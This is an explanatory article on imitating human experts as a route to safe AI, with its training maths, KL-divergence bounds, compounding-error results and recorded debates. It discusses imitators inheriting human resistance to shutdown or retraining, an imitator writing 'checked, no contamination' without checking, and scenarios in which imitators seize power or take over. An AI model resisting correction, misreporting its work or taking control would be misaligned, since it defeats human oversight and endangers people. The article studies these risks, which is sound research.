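# Imitating human experts as a route to safe AI

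## What a human imitator is and where the proposal came from

Imitating human experts is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend. Developers would train a model to predict what a competent, well-meaning person would write or do in a given situation, and the system would then do what the model predicts. Supporters argue that such a system would stick to the kinds of plans people come up with. Because software is easy to copy and can run faster than a brain, copies of a model trained on a few experts could do the work of a very large research staff. Supporters usually suggest having the copies work on AI safety.

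A laboratory could train a model on the working papers of a dozen materials scientists, including their notebooks, drafts, code, emails, and records of what they tried after each result. Somebody then gives the model the first eleven pages of an unfinished research plan and asks for page twelve. The model writes a page that proposes heating the next sample more slowly, gives a reason, and drops an idea from page nine that no longer looks promising. The laboratory runs the experiment, adds the result to the file, and asks for page thirteen. Each time, the model writes something like what those scientists would probably have written, and nobody has told a program to search for the plan with the best chance of scientific success.

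The scientists here are the *demonstrator*, the person or group whose behaviour the model learns from. The model by itself is a *predictor*, which assigns probabilities to what comes next. A *human imitator* is a model trained to choose its outputs with the same probabilities as the demonstrator would in the same situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both imitator and demonstrator as policies, which are rules for picking an action given everything that has passed between the actor and its environment so far. They write that anyone who runs an imitator probably wants events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. An imitator is *faithful* if it matches the demonstrator closely enough that events that would be rare with the demonstrator acting are also rare with the imitator acting.

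### Training and sampling

The training is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), describe it for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network receives a context from the past, such as the notebook up to a Tuesday afternoon, and returns a probability for each possible next action. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a slightly higher probability to the action the person actually took, then moves on to another context. With text, the action is the next word or a fragment of one.

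A penalty drives the nudges. If the person did *a* in situation *s*, and the model gave that action the probability π(*a* | *s*), the standard penalty is

−log π(*a* | *s*).

If a model gave the scientist's actual next word a probability of one half, its penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). If it gave that word a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore penalizes a model most for treating something the person went on to do as nearly impossible. The penalty does not depend on whether the word was wise or whether the experiment worked.

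Over many records, the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the person's habits. Suppose that after a failed measurement these scientists repeat it seven times in ten and change the method three times in ten. Unless the notebook contains something that distinguishes the two kinds of case, no model can do better in the long run than to predict 0.7 and 0.3. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), a paper on artificial agents that work alongside people, writes the usual target as π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) ≈ p<sub>H</sub>(*a* | *s*), where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model's probability for an action, θ stands for the model's parameters, and p<sub>H</sub> is the human's probability for the same action. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning.

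Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. It is how much more surprising one party's actions are, on average, under the other party's probabilities than under its own. It is zero when the two sets agree. Otherwise, its value can depend on which party's actions are used.

To write a page using a model's probabilities, a program draws a word at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text, gets the probabilities for the next word, and repeats until the page is full. This is called sampling. The scientists repeat a failed measurement about seven times in ten, and an imitator that samples does the same, whereas a system that always chose the most likely option would repeat it every time. Sampling also works outside prose. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess if someone plays its predictions on a board.

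The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How common is imitation?* (2016), called imitation a dominant way of training machine learning systems, even if few people describe it that way. Object recognisers copy human labellers, translation systems copy human translators, and transcription software copies human transcribers. The definition has since widened. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines the "expert" as one or more proficient agents and notes that the field no longer learns only from humans. The safety proposal needs the older definition, in which the expert is human, because its case for safety depends entirely on what people would do.

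### How the idea developed

In *Against mimicry* (2016), a piece from his AI control blog available on Arbital, Christiano introduced the "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. In 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger asked in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* whether a model that copies human decisions might learn a dangerous planning process that differs from the human one. Later that year, Michael Cohen asked in his post *Just Imitate Humans?* whether enough human-imitating agents, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly general AI.

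In 2022, John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, discussed the version with simulated alignment researchers and called it easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treated large language models as predictors of the world and studied how users might steer them towards predicting text by humans and away from predicting text by malign AI systems. In November 2025, Cohen and Hutter replied in *AI Magazine* to six arguments that an advanced imitator would pose an extinction risk, including one by Krueger.

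### Whose behaviour, in what situation

A person is never literally in a machine's position, so the copycat needs a convention for what being in that position means. Christiano imagines the user operating the system remotely, acting in their own interest as before, but producing outputs in exactly the format the machine would use. The user will know things that the machine does not. For example, the scientist writing page twelve may remember a conversation over lunch that never reached the file. Christiano leaves the predictor to handle this gap using the information it has, so the conversation only adds uncertainty about what she will write.

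He also allows the demonstrator to be a person assisted by a machine. Robots already perform movements that a human would find very hard to control by hand. So one AI could handle the basic motions while the person strings them together, and a second AI could learn from their combined demonstration.

In Cohen's set-up, a group of people in a house with a computer receive images, video and audio and respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, whatever comes between keystrokes is an observation, and the household as a whole is the demonstrator. Cohen adds that these can be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Once the designers have recorded enough, they choose the single policy that best accounts for the record, considering both how well it fits the keystrokes and how plausible it was beforehand, and freeze it. A frozen policy is comparatively quick to run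 because the system no longer has to keep track of many rival explanations of the household's behavior. All this assumes unlimited computation and a list of candidate policies that includes the true one. Cohen says a real system would have to use approximations.

The person can stay involved after the recordings end. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions* (2016), Christiano imagined a system that gives each task a 1 percent chance of going to a human and has the AI do the rest as the human would. This keeps providing new examples of what the person does.

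An imitator answers a question about the world by giving the answer humans would give. Asked whether an alloy will crack, it returns what scientists would write about cracking, including their mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes a predictor that should give the probability of the crack itself, as close as possible to what ideal reasoning from the evidence would give, without acquiring any tendency to imitate what humans would say. The paper counts learning to imitate people among the sources of agency that its training conditions should remove. The proposal to build imitators assumes nearly the opposite, that a human's way of acting is safe to copy.

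### Prediction and simulation

Wentworth's post relies on a distinction between simulation and prediction, which people tend to blur when they talk about "simulating researchers". A *simulation* runs a model of a person forward in an environment that somebody has chosen. His ideal case is the mind upload, where researchers are put into software and left to work in a stable environment for a long time. A *prediction* concerns text that will appear in the actual world. He writes that people usually have prediction in mind, for instance prompting a language model for one of his own posts from the year 2050. The answer to that prompt is a guess at what the real 2050 will contain under his name, and it depends on everything that happens to the world before then. An uploaded researcher could spend the same number of years in an environment where none of those things happen.

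Hubinger and colleagues explain why a language model counts as a predictor by comparing its training to learning what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data, in which people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and software collects it, filters it and cuts it into pieces. To predict the camera's output well, a model needs some representation of the world behind it. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that large models simulate a single author at a time, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant matters more coarsely. In the laboratory's case, a good prediction of page twelve might draw on which instruments the scientists own and who will read the plan.

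Users steer such a predictor by *conditioning*, which means fixing part of the input, such as an author, a date or an opening passage, and letting the model predict the rest. The eleven finished pages are one such condition, and a name at the top of a blank page is another. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have led to the fixed text, then predicts what follows from them. For example, a user can condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the outcome a year later. The model then has to infer what happened during that year.

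But a user can fix only what the model observes. When "New York Times" appears above an article, a good predictor will still assign some probability to somebody else having typed those words and the article not being on the newspaper's website. Wentworth's stable research environment has a similar limit. A prompt only selects among the texts that the model predicts for this world, so he thought that moving the researchers to a different world would require changing the model's internals. He knew of early work that made such changes with decent results, but doubted that it could yet handle anything as complicated as a world in which alignment researchers succeed.

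Requests for new research also lead *out of distribution*, into situations unlike those in the training data. Page twelve of a plan that resembles the previous forty is close to that data, while a paper from 2050 is far from it. Some distance is unavoidable if the purpose is to see ideas nobody has had yet.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the similar term "human simulator" with a different meaning. There it refers to a model that answers questions with what a human would believe after seeing the same evidence, instead of with what the model itself knows. If a thief has tampered with a security camera so that a stolen diamond still appears on screen, a human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

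### The language models of 2026

Large language models are the obvious starting point for an imitator, since they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. They are then changed by *reinforcement learning*, which is training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score from a human rater or an automatic test. In 2016 Christiano listed reinforcement learning as the most prominent area where imitation was rare. By 2024 it had become a standard stage in building language models. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) described all cutting-edge models as reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive "base policy". They are tied to it by a penalty on KL divergence, which grows as the trained model moves away from the original predictor.

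The leading models of 2026 still begin with text prediction but then go through reinforcement learning, so they are not pure imitators. When asked for page twelve, such a model gives an answer shaped partly by how scientists write and partly by what earned high scores in training. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether "predictor" is still a good description of a model after reinforcement learning from human ratings.

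## The argument that an imitator's plans stay within human bounds

Suppose the imitator is an exact copy, so that in every situation it gives each action the same probability as the scientists would. Then every event over the whole project has the same probability with the imitator at the keyboard as with the scientists. To see why, take one particular run of events. The writer does *a*<sub>1</sub>, the world answers with *o*<sub>1</sub>, the writer does *a*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The probability of that run is

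π(*a*<sub>1</sub>) × μ(*o*<sub>1</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub>) × π(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>) × μ(*o*<sub>2</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) × …

where π gives the probabilities of the writer's actions and μ those of the world's responses. Replacing the scientists with an exact copy leaves every π factor as it was. The μ factors stay the same too, as long as the world responds to a page in the same way whoever wrote it. An event such as "the laboratory takes over the regional power grid" is a collection of runs like this one, so its total probability doesn't change either.

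Suppose a group of scientists wants a better alloy, and the surest way to get one is, conceivably, to seize every furnace and power station in the country. A program that ranked plans only by their chance of success could choose that plan. An exact imitator of the scientists would propose it only as often as they would, which is almost never.

Christiano summed up this argument on Arbital by saying that the copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do." He thought this ruled out most catastrophes, including an elaborate scheme to take over the world, unless the user would devise one in the AI's place. He also liked how easy the argument is to understand. But he concluded in the same piece that a real system would have no such guarantee, because machines can't match people exactly in any rich domain.

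Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained enough control over humanity to leave everyone else defenceless, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took that much control and then let humanity die out would therefore differ from any human in both respects, and anyone could easily tell the two apart. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so a difference that large should be among the least likely to remain after training. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from an imitator needs to argue carefully for every step.

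Proponents of this argument contrast imitators with long-term planning agents that developers train to be as competent as possible. They argue that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like the planning they fear from such agents. For example, people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, or who manufacture ever smaller chips, don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed.

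The claim is a narrow one. It concerns extinction, and it leaves room for an imitator to do a great deal of ordinary harm.

### Producing a plan and approving it

The argument covers plans that a person would produce, whether or not anyone would approve of them. Suppose one of the scientists sometimes drafts a plan late on a Friday that skips the control sample, then rereads it on Monday and throws it out. The draft is human-plausible because she had a real chance of writing it. A faithful imitator will write such drafts about as often as she does, but they will be reviewed only if somebody arranges it.

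A reviewer can also approve a plan that no person would have produced. For example, a search program might find a four-hundred-step procedure that no chemist would have thought of, and the reviewer might check and approve it. Her approval means that she found nothing wrong with it. She gets no extra reassurance from the argument from imitation, because the plan came from outside the range of things people do.

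A laboratory can use both protections by having an imitator write drafts and a person review them. But if the laboratory picks the draft with the highest approval score from a large number, it selects for whatever impresses the reviewer, and the drafts she sees are no longer a fair sample of what people write.

### What the argument assumes

To get from an exact copy on paper to a safe system in a laboratory, five things have to be true.

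1. The people are safe in the situations the system will face. An exact copy of a reckless chemist is reckless.
2. The copy is faithful. In the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread, Cohen pointed to a formal result for an idealised predictor that starts with the true policy among its candidates. After enough data, it comes within any chosen margin ε of the true probability of every event, including events far in the future. An event with probability *p* under the demonstrator then has probability of at most *p* + ε under the imitator, so ε has to be tiny when the event is a catastrophe.
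3. The predictor has the right situation in mind. It should be predicting what these scientists would write, and not what a novelist or another AI would write under their names.
4. Large numbers and teamwork don't make rare acts common. Something that one scientist does once in a million days will happen daily among a million copies.
5. Nothing else selects the outputs. Leading language models already fail this condition, since reinforcement learning has altered them, as Cohen and colleagues point out. A goal-pursuing process inside the predictor would break it as well, though Cohen and Hutter think such a process unlikely.

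Only the assumption about people would still need defending if the engineering were perfect.

### Whether people are safe enough to copy

A system that stays within human bounds can still commit fraud, build weapons and make mistakes, because people do. In some versions of the proposal, it would do a few of these on purpose. In the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread, Cohen's sample tasks for his imitators included monitoring individuals, hacking, and phishing, for instance by posing as a publisher to get an author to download a file containing hidden code. An exact imitator would reproduce a person's phishing even if that person did it for a good cause.

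Cohen relied on developers' ability to choose whom to copy. He wrote that if the training data came from well-adjusted people, he didn't expect everyone to end up dead, however strange the imitators' circumstances became. He suggested that anyone worried about what an imitator might do ask what the real people would do if the system called them in to choose the action.

A careful developer's choice doesn't bind anyone else. When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, Geoffrey Miller replied that some people do want mass death, including religious extremists and radical environmentalists. Grilo answered that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models, given that Google's Gemini had cost $630 million, and that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to cause it alone. The point about cost is weaker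 than it looks, because a group that wants to imitate a fanatic doesn't have to train a model. If it can get hold of one that has already learned from everyone's writing, it can prompt that model with the fanatic's name. Grilo's other point holds up better, since an imitated fanatic is limited to what fanatics can think of.

### Conduct under power that nobody has held

In Cohen's thread, a commenter called shminux raised the harder question of what ordinary, decent people would do with far more power than anyone has had. Shminux wrote that people are fairly benign while they have little power compared with others, but that individuals and groups that gain power often turn against other people. He expected that if developers copied people in those harmless situations and then added computing power, the copies would become a clique hostile to real humans.

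In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai compared people with machine learning systems, which often go wrong on inputs unlike those they learned from. He saw no reason to expect human values to be free of the same weakness. The problem isn't limited to imitators. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* discusses it as the "King Lear problem": it's hard to know how someone will behave once they have power over you if you have only watched them without it.

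Matthew Barnett applied the point to Cohen and Hutter in the Forum discussion. He agreed that imitation is probably safe but found their argument weak. He said that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, so there is "zero data" on whether people would do it if they could. He thought some people would certainly choose to rule over everyone else.

Grilo replied that few people even pursue that kind of power. Someone who receives $10 million has little reason to take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, because investing it safely would already do a lot for their own happiness and their family's. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that acquired it suddenly would be a poor imitation. There would probably be many imitators, and he expected them to keep any single one from becoming far more powerful than the rest. Finally, people enjoy power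 partly because others praise them for it, and a ruler who let humanity die out would lose that praise along with their family and friends.

Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably share the human tendency to care less about each additional million, and so would avoid very large risks. He also agreed that a single imitator was unlikely to gain control suddenly over people and all the other imitators, but he attributed this safety to a lack of godlike powers rather than to human-like motives. He disagreed about why people gain power gradually, arguing that they have no way to gain it quickly. He would be surprised if fewer than 1 percent of people, or even fewer than 10 percent, would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent if given the chance. Both this and Grilo's view that very few would are guesses about human nature, with no survey to support them.

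Barnett has the stronger argument about history. The proposal copies people's motives but changes their circumstances by running many copies at high speed. As a group, the copies may escape the limits that kept any one person from taking over. The historical record is therefore reassuring only to the extent that motives explain it, and nobody knows how much of it they explain. Cohen and Hutter also rely on human inability when they say that an imitator's story about a superintelligence conquering the world would be harmless, because human authors can't write a plan that would really work.

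Barnett's objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. To cause extinction in the way Cohen and Hutter describe, an imitator has to gain total control and then cause or allow everyone's death. The objection weakens the evidence that imitators would rarely gain total control. Barnett still said he was fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want everyone to die, though he considered that a weak thing to be able to say about a situation nobody has been in. Grilo agreed that a random person who suddenly gained control of everyone would pose a significant risk of tyranny, so the two disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Bad rule by imitators would be a disaster even if everyone survived.

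Nobody has seen what the scientists would do with power over everyone, so nobody knows what an exact copy of them would do either. The predictor would also have to extrapolate their behavior from notebooks and emails, with no record to check its prediction against.

### Moderate errors in copied values

Dai raised a related worry in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread. He argued that an imitator needs an accurate model of human values to be safe, whereas a reinforcement learner can become dangerous with only a rough one, because it just has to understand that people want something different and will probably resist. Cohen gave four reasons why a moderate error in an imitator's values need not be disastrous, though he set aside the possibility that training would produce a separate planner with its own goals.

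His first reason was that the imitator wouldn't know about the error. To know how its values differed from a real person's, it would need an accurate model of the person plus an account of the difference. But a system with an accurate model of the person could use that model to make its predictions, which would be simpler and more accurate. Any error that remains in an efficient imitator should therefore be one the system can't detect, and it has no reason to secretly plan to advance values it doesn't know are unusual.

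He also thought that errors matter less in an imitator than in an optimiser. A reinforcement learner with a slightly wrong goal may pursue the wrong part to extremes. An imitator would cause a comparable disaster only if it modelled the person as completely indifferent to human life, which would be a huge mistake about almost anyone.

The third reason was that operators keep control. They can give the imitators tasks that people can do and reward them for the work. If everyone is reasonably happy, an imitator would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. The fourth reason was that even if imitators did end up in charge, they would optimise lazily and with common sense, as people do.

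The reasons about undetected errors and lazy optimisation are plausible, but Cohen supported them only with argument, not experiments. The reason about operators raises the problem of power again, this time with the people who control the imitators. He thought 7 billion imitators would certainly be enough to police the world, at one watcher per person, and that real people could keep such a force in line by controlling what it sees and what rewards it receives. He called the arrangement "a dictator's dream". He also said it was already close to an existential catastrophe because the imitated people might experience being imprisoned, though he thought careful design of the training data could avoid this.

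Dai replied that running such a system might corrupt the values of the real people at the top, and Cohen called this a good point. The fewer people control the imitators, the more the outcome depends on what those people are like after years of that much power.

### Whether a safe AI needs a human-like mind

Much of the appeal of imitation is that a human-like mind seems safer than an alien one. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, examined that idea in a December 2025 talk responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his summary, they argue that current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that what such an AI most wants is a world people would consider worthless, and that a superintelligent one could take over and create that world. If they are right, giving AIs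 human drives might seem to solve the problem.

Carlsmith thinks the danger comes mainly from the power involved. He asked his audience how they would feel about having a human as an arbitrarily powerful dictator of the universe, and answered "not great" himself. Under extreme optimisation, even small flaws in a ruler's values could have terrible results, and humans have flaws too.

Carlsmith would rather have developers build AIs that follow instructions safely and don't go rogue, and he doesn't think this requires human values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the essay behind the talk, he argued that the most important motives are those that lead an AI to reject particular actions, such as resisting shutdown. An honest person refuses to tell a lie even when refusing means they will tell five lies later, because they are judging that one act, not trying to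 minimise lying overall. Somebody with a slightly different idea of honesty would refuse a slightly different set of statements, and that might be fine. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which are often reliable enough to use even though they can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no human would do.

People do rather badly by this standard. In the talk, Carlsmith pointed out that humans don't let others shut them down and don't like being brainwashed, though so far they haven't tried to kill everyone. An exact imitator would share this reluctance if it understood its position. Cohen had accepted in 2019 that if the real household would begin to suspect it was running on a computer, the imitation would too. It isn't obvious what decent people would do if they learned that their employer planned to retrain them or switch them off. Carlsmith noted that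 this isn't a normal situation for a human, and that some of the safety measures people want for AIs would be ethically problematic if applied to humans.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, co-written by Cohen, lists self-preservation as a drive that language models may pick up by learning to predict human text, and warns that human-like drives combined with superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. This is consistent with Cohen's paper with Hutter, which argued only that pure imitators would probably not cause extinction. But it makes it harder to assume that a human-like AI is safe.

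Human-like behavior still has a practical advantage because people can predict it. Carlsmith says that strange motives make it harder to foresee how an AI will act in a new case, and he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power. In his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he adds that a world transformed by AI will force people to extend their concepts to situations nobody has faced. A faithful imitator would extend ideas like "harmless" roughly as its demonstrators would, including making their mistakes, which other people would have some chance of predicting.

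The advice on testing in Carlsmith's talk suits imitators particularly well. He imagines a brain emulation of one man, whom the developers get to know thoroughly before they give him a high-stakes job. They shouldn't give him an intelligence-enhancing drug at the same time, because they would then be relying on a mind they hadn't tested. A laboratory could likewise freeze its imitator and widen the model's responsibilities a little at a time. There may still be a first day on which the model could do enormous damage, and earlier tests can only approximate that day. Carlsmith thinks it might be possible to limit an AI's options so well that the day never comes.

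## How errors in the copy change what it does

So far the imitator has been an exact copy of the scientists. A trained model will only be a close copy, and with the kind of closeness that training produces, it can still do things the scientists would never do.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Take a single situation. Write p<sub>H</sub>(*a*) for the probability that the human takes action *a*, and π(*a*) for the probability that the imitator does. There are two KL divergences between them:

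KL(human, imitator) = Σ p<sub>H</sub>(*a*) log [p<sub>H</sub>(*a*) / π(*a*)]

KL(imitator, human) = Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*) / p<sub>H</sub>(*a*)]

Each sum runs over all possible actions and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. KL(human, imitator) weights each action by how often the human takes it, so an action the human never takes adds nothing directly to the sum. KL(imitator, human) weights each action by how often the imitator takes it, and it is infinite if the imitator ever takes an action that the human has zero probability of taking.

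Training the imitator to predict the scientists' work reduces KL(human, imitator). This is because the average prediction penalty over a long record of that work equals this divergence plus a term for the scientists' own unpredictability, which no model can remove.

Suppose a person always takes action A in some situation and never takes action B, while the imitator takes B with probability 0.001. KL(human, imitator) is then log(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, and a developer watching the training curve would probably think training had succeeded. KL(imitator, human) is infinite, because the imitator sometimes takes an action the person never takes. If the imitator faces the same choice 10,000 times independently, it will take B about ten times, and the chance that it never does is roughly 1 in 22,000. This would be serious if B were switching off a furnace alarm, though it would hardly matter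 if B were a spelling mistake. Later reinforcement learning could also make B common if it happened to score well.

So safety needs a limit on KL(imitator, human), but developers can't train on that instead. They would need to know how likely the scientist was to write each thing the model writes, and her notebooks contain only what she wrote. They also can't establish from a finite record that a probability is zero. After 5,000 examples of A, a model that never takes B fits the data about 150 times better than the model above, but almost no better than a model that takes B once in a billion times.

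Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on KL(imitator, human) for an imitator that asks the human when it is unsure. They point out that a limit in this direction allows for events that only the human would cause, but not for events that only the imitator would cause. Their limit grows in proportion to *t*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *t* is the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks towards zero but the total can keep growing.

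Even a small total protects less than one might hope. Let *p* be the probability of some event under the human and *q* its probability under the imitator. If KL(imitator, human) over a whole project is *K*, then

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)] ≤ *K*.

With *K* at 1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the scientists could still have about a 6 percent chance under the imitator. The limit on *q* falls only logarithmically as *p* falls.

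Errors of omission can be just as hard to see in the training penalty. Suppose a scientist stops the experiment about once in 10,000 pages because something seems wrong, and the model assigns stopping a probability of one in a million. This adds about 0.0004 nats per page to the average penalty, less than half of what act B added, no matter how important it was to stop.

Dai raised a version of this problem in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread. He asked how developers could focus an imitator's limited capacity on a person's values and strategic reasoning rather than on details like an image that happens to trigger an old memory. An AI pursuing a goal would work out for itself which parts of a human to model carefully. Cohen answered that the task and the person's approach to it determine most of what the person does, so he expected the remaining errors to be mostly in quirks, which he thought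 were safe to ignore. That is plausible for routine work, but the scientist's rare decision to stop is not a quirk, and a model could miss it while predicting nearly every page well.

### When the copy cannot do what the person does

More data can shrink these errors if the model is able to learn what the person does. Christiano's main objection to imitation on Arbital concerns a machine that can't learn this. In his example, a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and in her other attempts the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does.

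Anyone would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so by several natural measures the robot imitates her best by failing every time:

| Robot's policy | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL(robot, human) | KL(human, robot) | How often a judge can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 5% | 3.0 nats | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stack slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

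Christiano said that constant failure minimises KL divergence, but he didn't specify the direction. It has to be KL(robot, human), which is infinite for any policy that sometimes succeeds slowly. The other direction, KL(human, robot), is infinite for every policy available to the robot, because the person often stacks quickly, which the robot can't do.

Cohen replied in the thread that ordinary sequence prediction minimises KL(human, imitator), the divergence from the human policy to the imitation policy. He didn't see why an approximation of ideal prediction would fail to do what people want. He accepted that an imitator with too little data, or a bad approximation, could fail as the robot does, but said it would learn every human ability that it "can" learn. He thought that wanting the robot to just solve the task amounted to wishing for a safe general AI.

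Cohen is right about the direction of the KL divergence, but changing it doesn't solve the robot's problem. Suppose the robot's model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a quick success, which makes KL(human, robot) finite. The divergence is still lowest when the rest of the probability goes to failure, because the person sometimes fails and never stacks slowly. His reply works better for a model that outputs text or motor commands. Such a model can put 95 percent of its probability on the person's quick movements even if the arm attached to it is too slow to carry them out, and what happens to the blocks then depends on the arm.

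Suppose a laboratory trains a model to imitate a scientist who examines each sample under a microscope and usually writes "checked, no contamination". If the model has only her notes, it can learn to write that sentence as often as she does without examining anything. Leaving the sentence out or asking somebody to look at the sample would be safer, but the model would then be imitating her less accurately, because she would do neither.

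When the copy and the person have different abilities, the best approximation isn't obvious. Suppose a person stacks a tower successfully 95 percent of the time, and a robot can do it only slowly. If the comparison covers only whether the tower stands, a robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time is a perfect match. If it also covers speed, a robot that always fails is a closer match. Someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter to the purpose of the task, and imitation was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Christiano concluded that the outcome depends on how a system approximates a target it can't reach. He thought it was sensible to fall back on maximisation, for instance by having the system maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour.

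He suggested another remedy in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, which is to have the person change the demonstration. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. A program trained to tell the two players apart may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. If the AI then trains to fool that program, it may chase stars and score very few points, even though it could have scored as well as the human without them. So the human looks at the rule, stops collecting stars, and tries to score highly in ways the AI could copy. The process repeats until the program can't easily tell the players apart.

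Christiano admits that this gets harder when the human and the AI take very different routes through the game, though an AI assistant might help the human play more like a machine. Cohen, commenting on a companion piece about meeting the machine halfway, thought the approach might get the worst of both worlds. In the laboratory, the scientist would have to plan experiments using only what the model can see, which might make her plans worse but would allow the model to follow them.

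### How small mistakes compound

A mistake also changes the situations that come after it. If the imitator writes an odd step on page twelve, then on page thirteen it has to continue a plan that the scientists would never have started. Their records contain few pages like that, so page thirteen is more likely to be odd as well.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from copying errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let *T* be the number of steps and ε the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. If every step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected total penalty is at most *T*<sup>2</sup>ε higher than the demonstrator's. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10, out of a possible 100. Roughly, the imitator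 has 100 chances to slip, each with probability 0.001, and one slip can spoil up to 100 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that errors do grow this way in some problems. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which the learner sees the correct previous item during training but later has to rely on its own previous output. For example, if each item in a sequence repeats the last, a slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip happens to correct it. With the same *T* and ε, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 for a learner that always saw the correct previous item.

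The better bound is *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When the demonstrator can always get back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant. With *u* = 1, the extra cost in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. For this bound, however, ε is the error rate in the situations the *imitator* reaches, and ordinary training provides no examples of those.

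Ross and colleagues collect the examples with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. They let the learner act, have the expert label each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, add these labels to the data, and train again. They tested it on steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

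Neither bound is very informative about catastrophes. The easier bound covers mistakes that people can undo. For example, a laboratory can replace a spoiled sample, so *u* is small for that mistake. But if a fire destroys the building, no scientist can take over and get back on course. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to *T*<sup>2</sup>ε.

Cohen and colleagues add that earlier formal work on imitation relied on environments that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. A program that handles a software company's clients by email can't restart its relationship with a client. They also object to capping how much harm a bad event can count for. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of many bad events but keep the chance of devastating ones far below 1 percent. A rise from one in a billion to 1 percent should therefore worry them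 much more than a rise from 1 to 2 percent, but the two increases have about the same effect on an average of harms scored from 0 to 1.

The bounds also count every disagreement as an error, which works for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. But the scientists repeat a failed measurement 70 percent of the time, so two perfect copies of them, sampling independently, would disagree 42 percent of the time.

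### Training on whole records

More recent theory is kinder to plain prediction training. Researchers call the penalty −log π(*a* | *s*) the log-loss. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a 2024 guarantee for this penalty that doesn't get worse as the task gets longer. It uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities over complete records are. Suppose that the true demonstrator is one of *N* candidate models and that training uses *n* independent complete records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest total log-loss satisfies

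(Hellinger distance)<sup>2</sup> ≤ 2 log(*N*/δ) / *n*.

The formula in the newer guarantee doesn't include the length of the task. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who started from a given error rate per step and asked how much damage it could do. The newer guarantee starts from the number of complete records and limits the error over a whole record at once.

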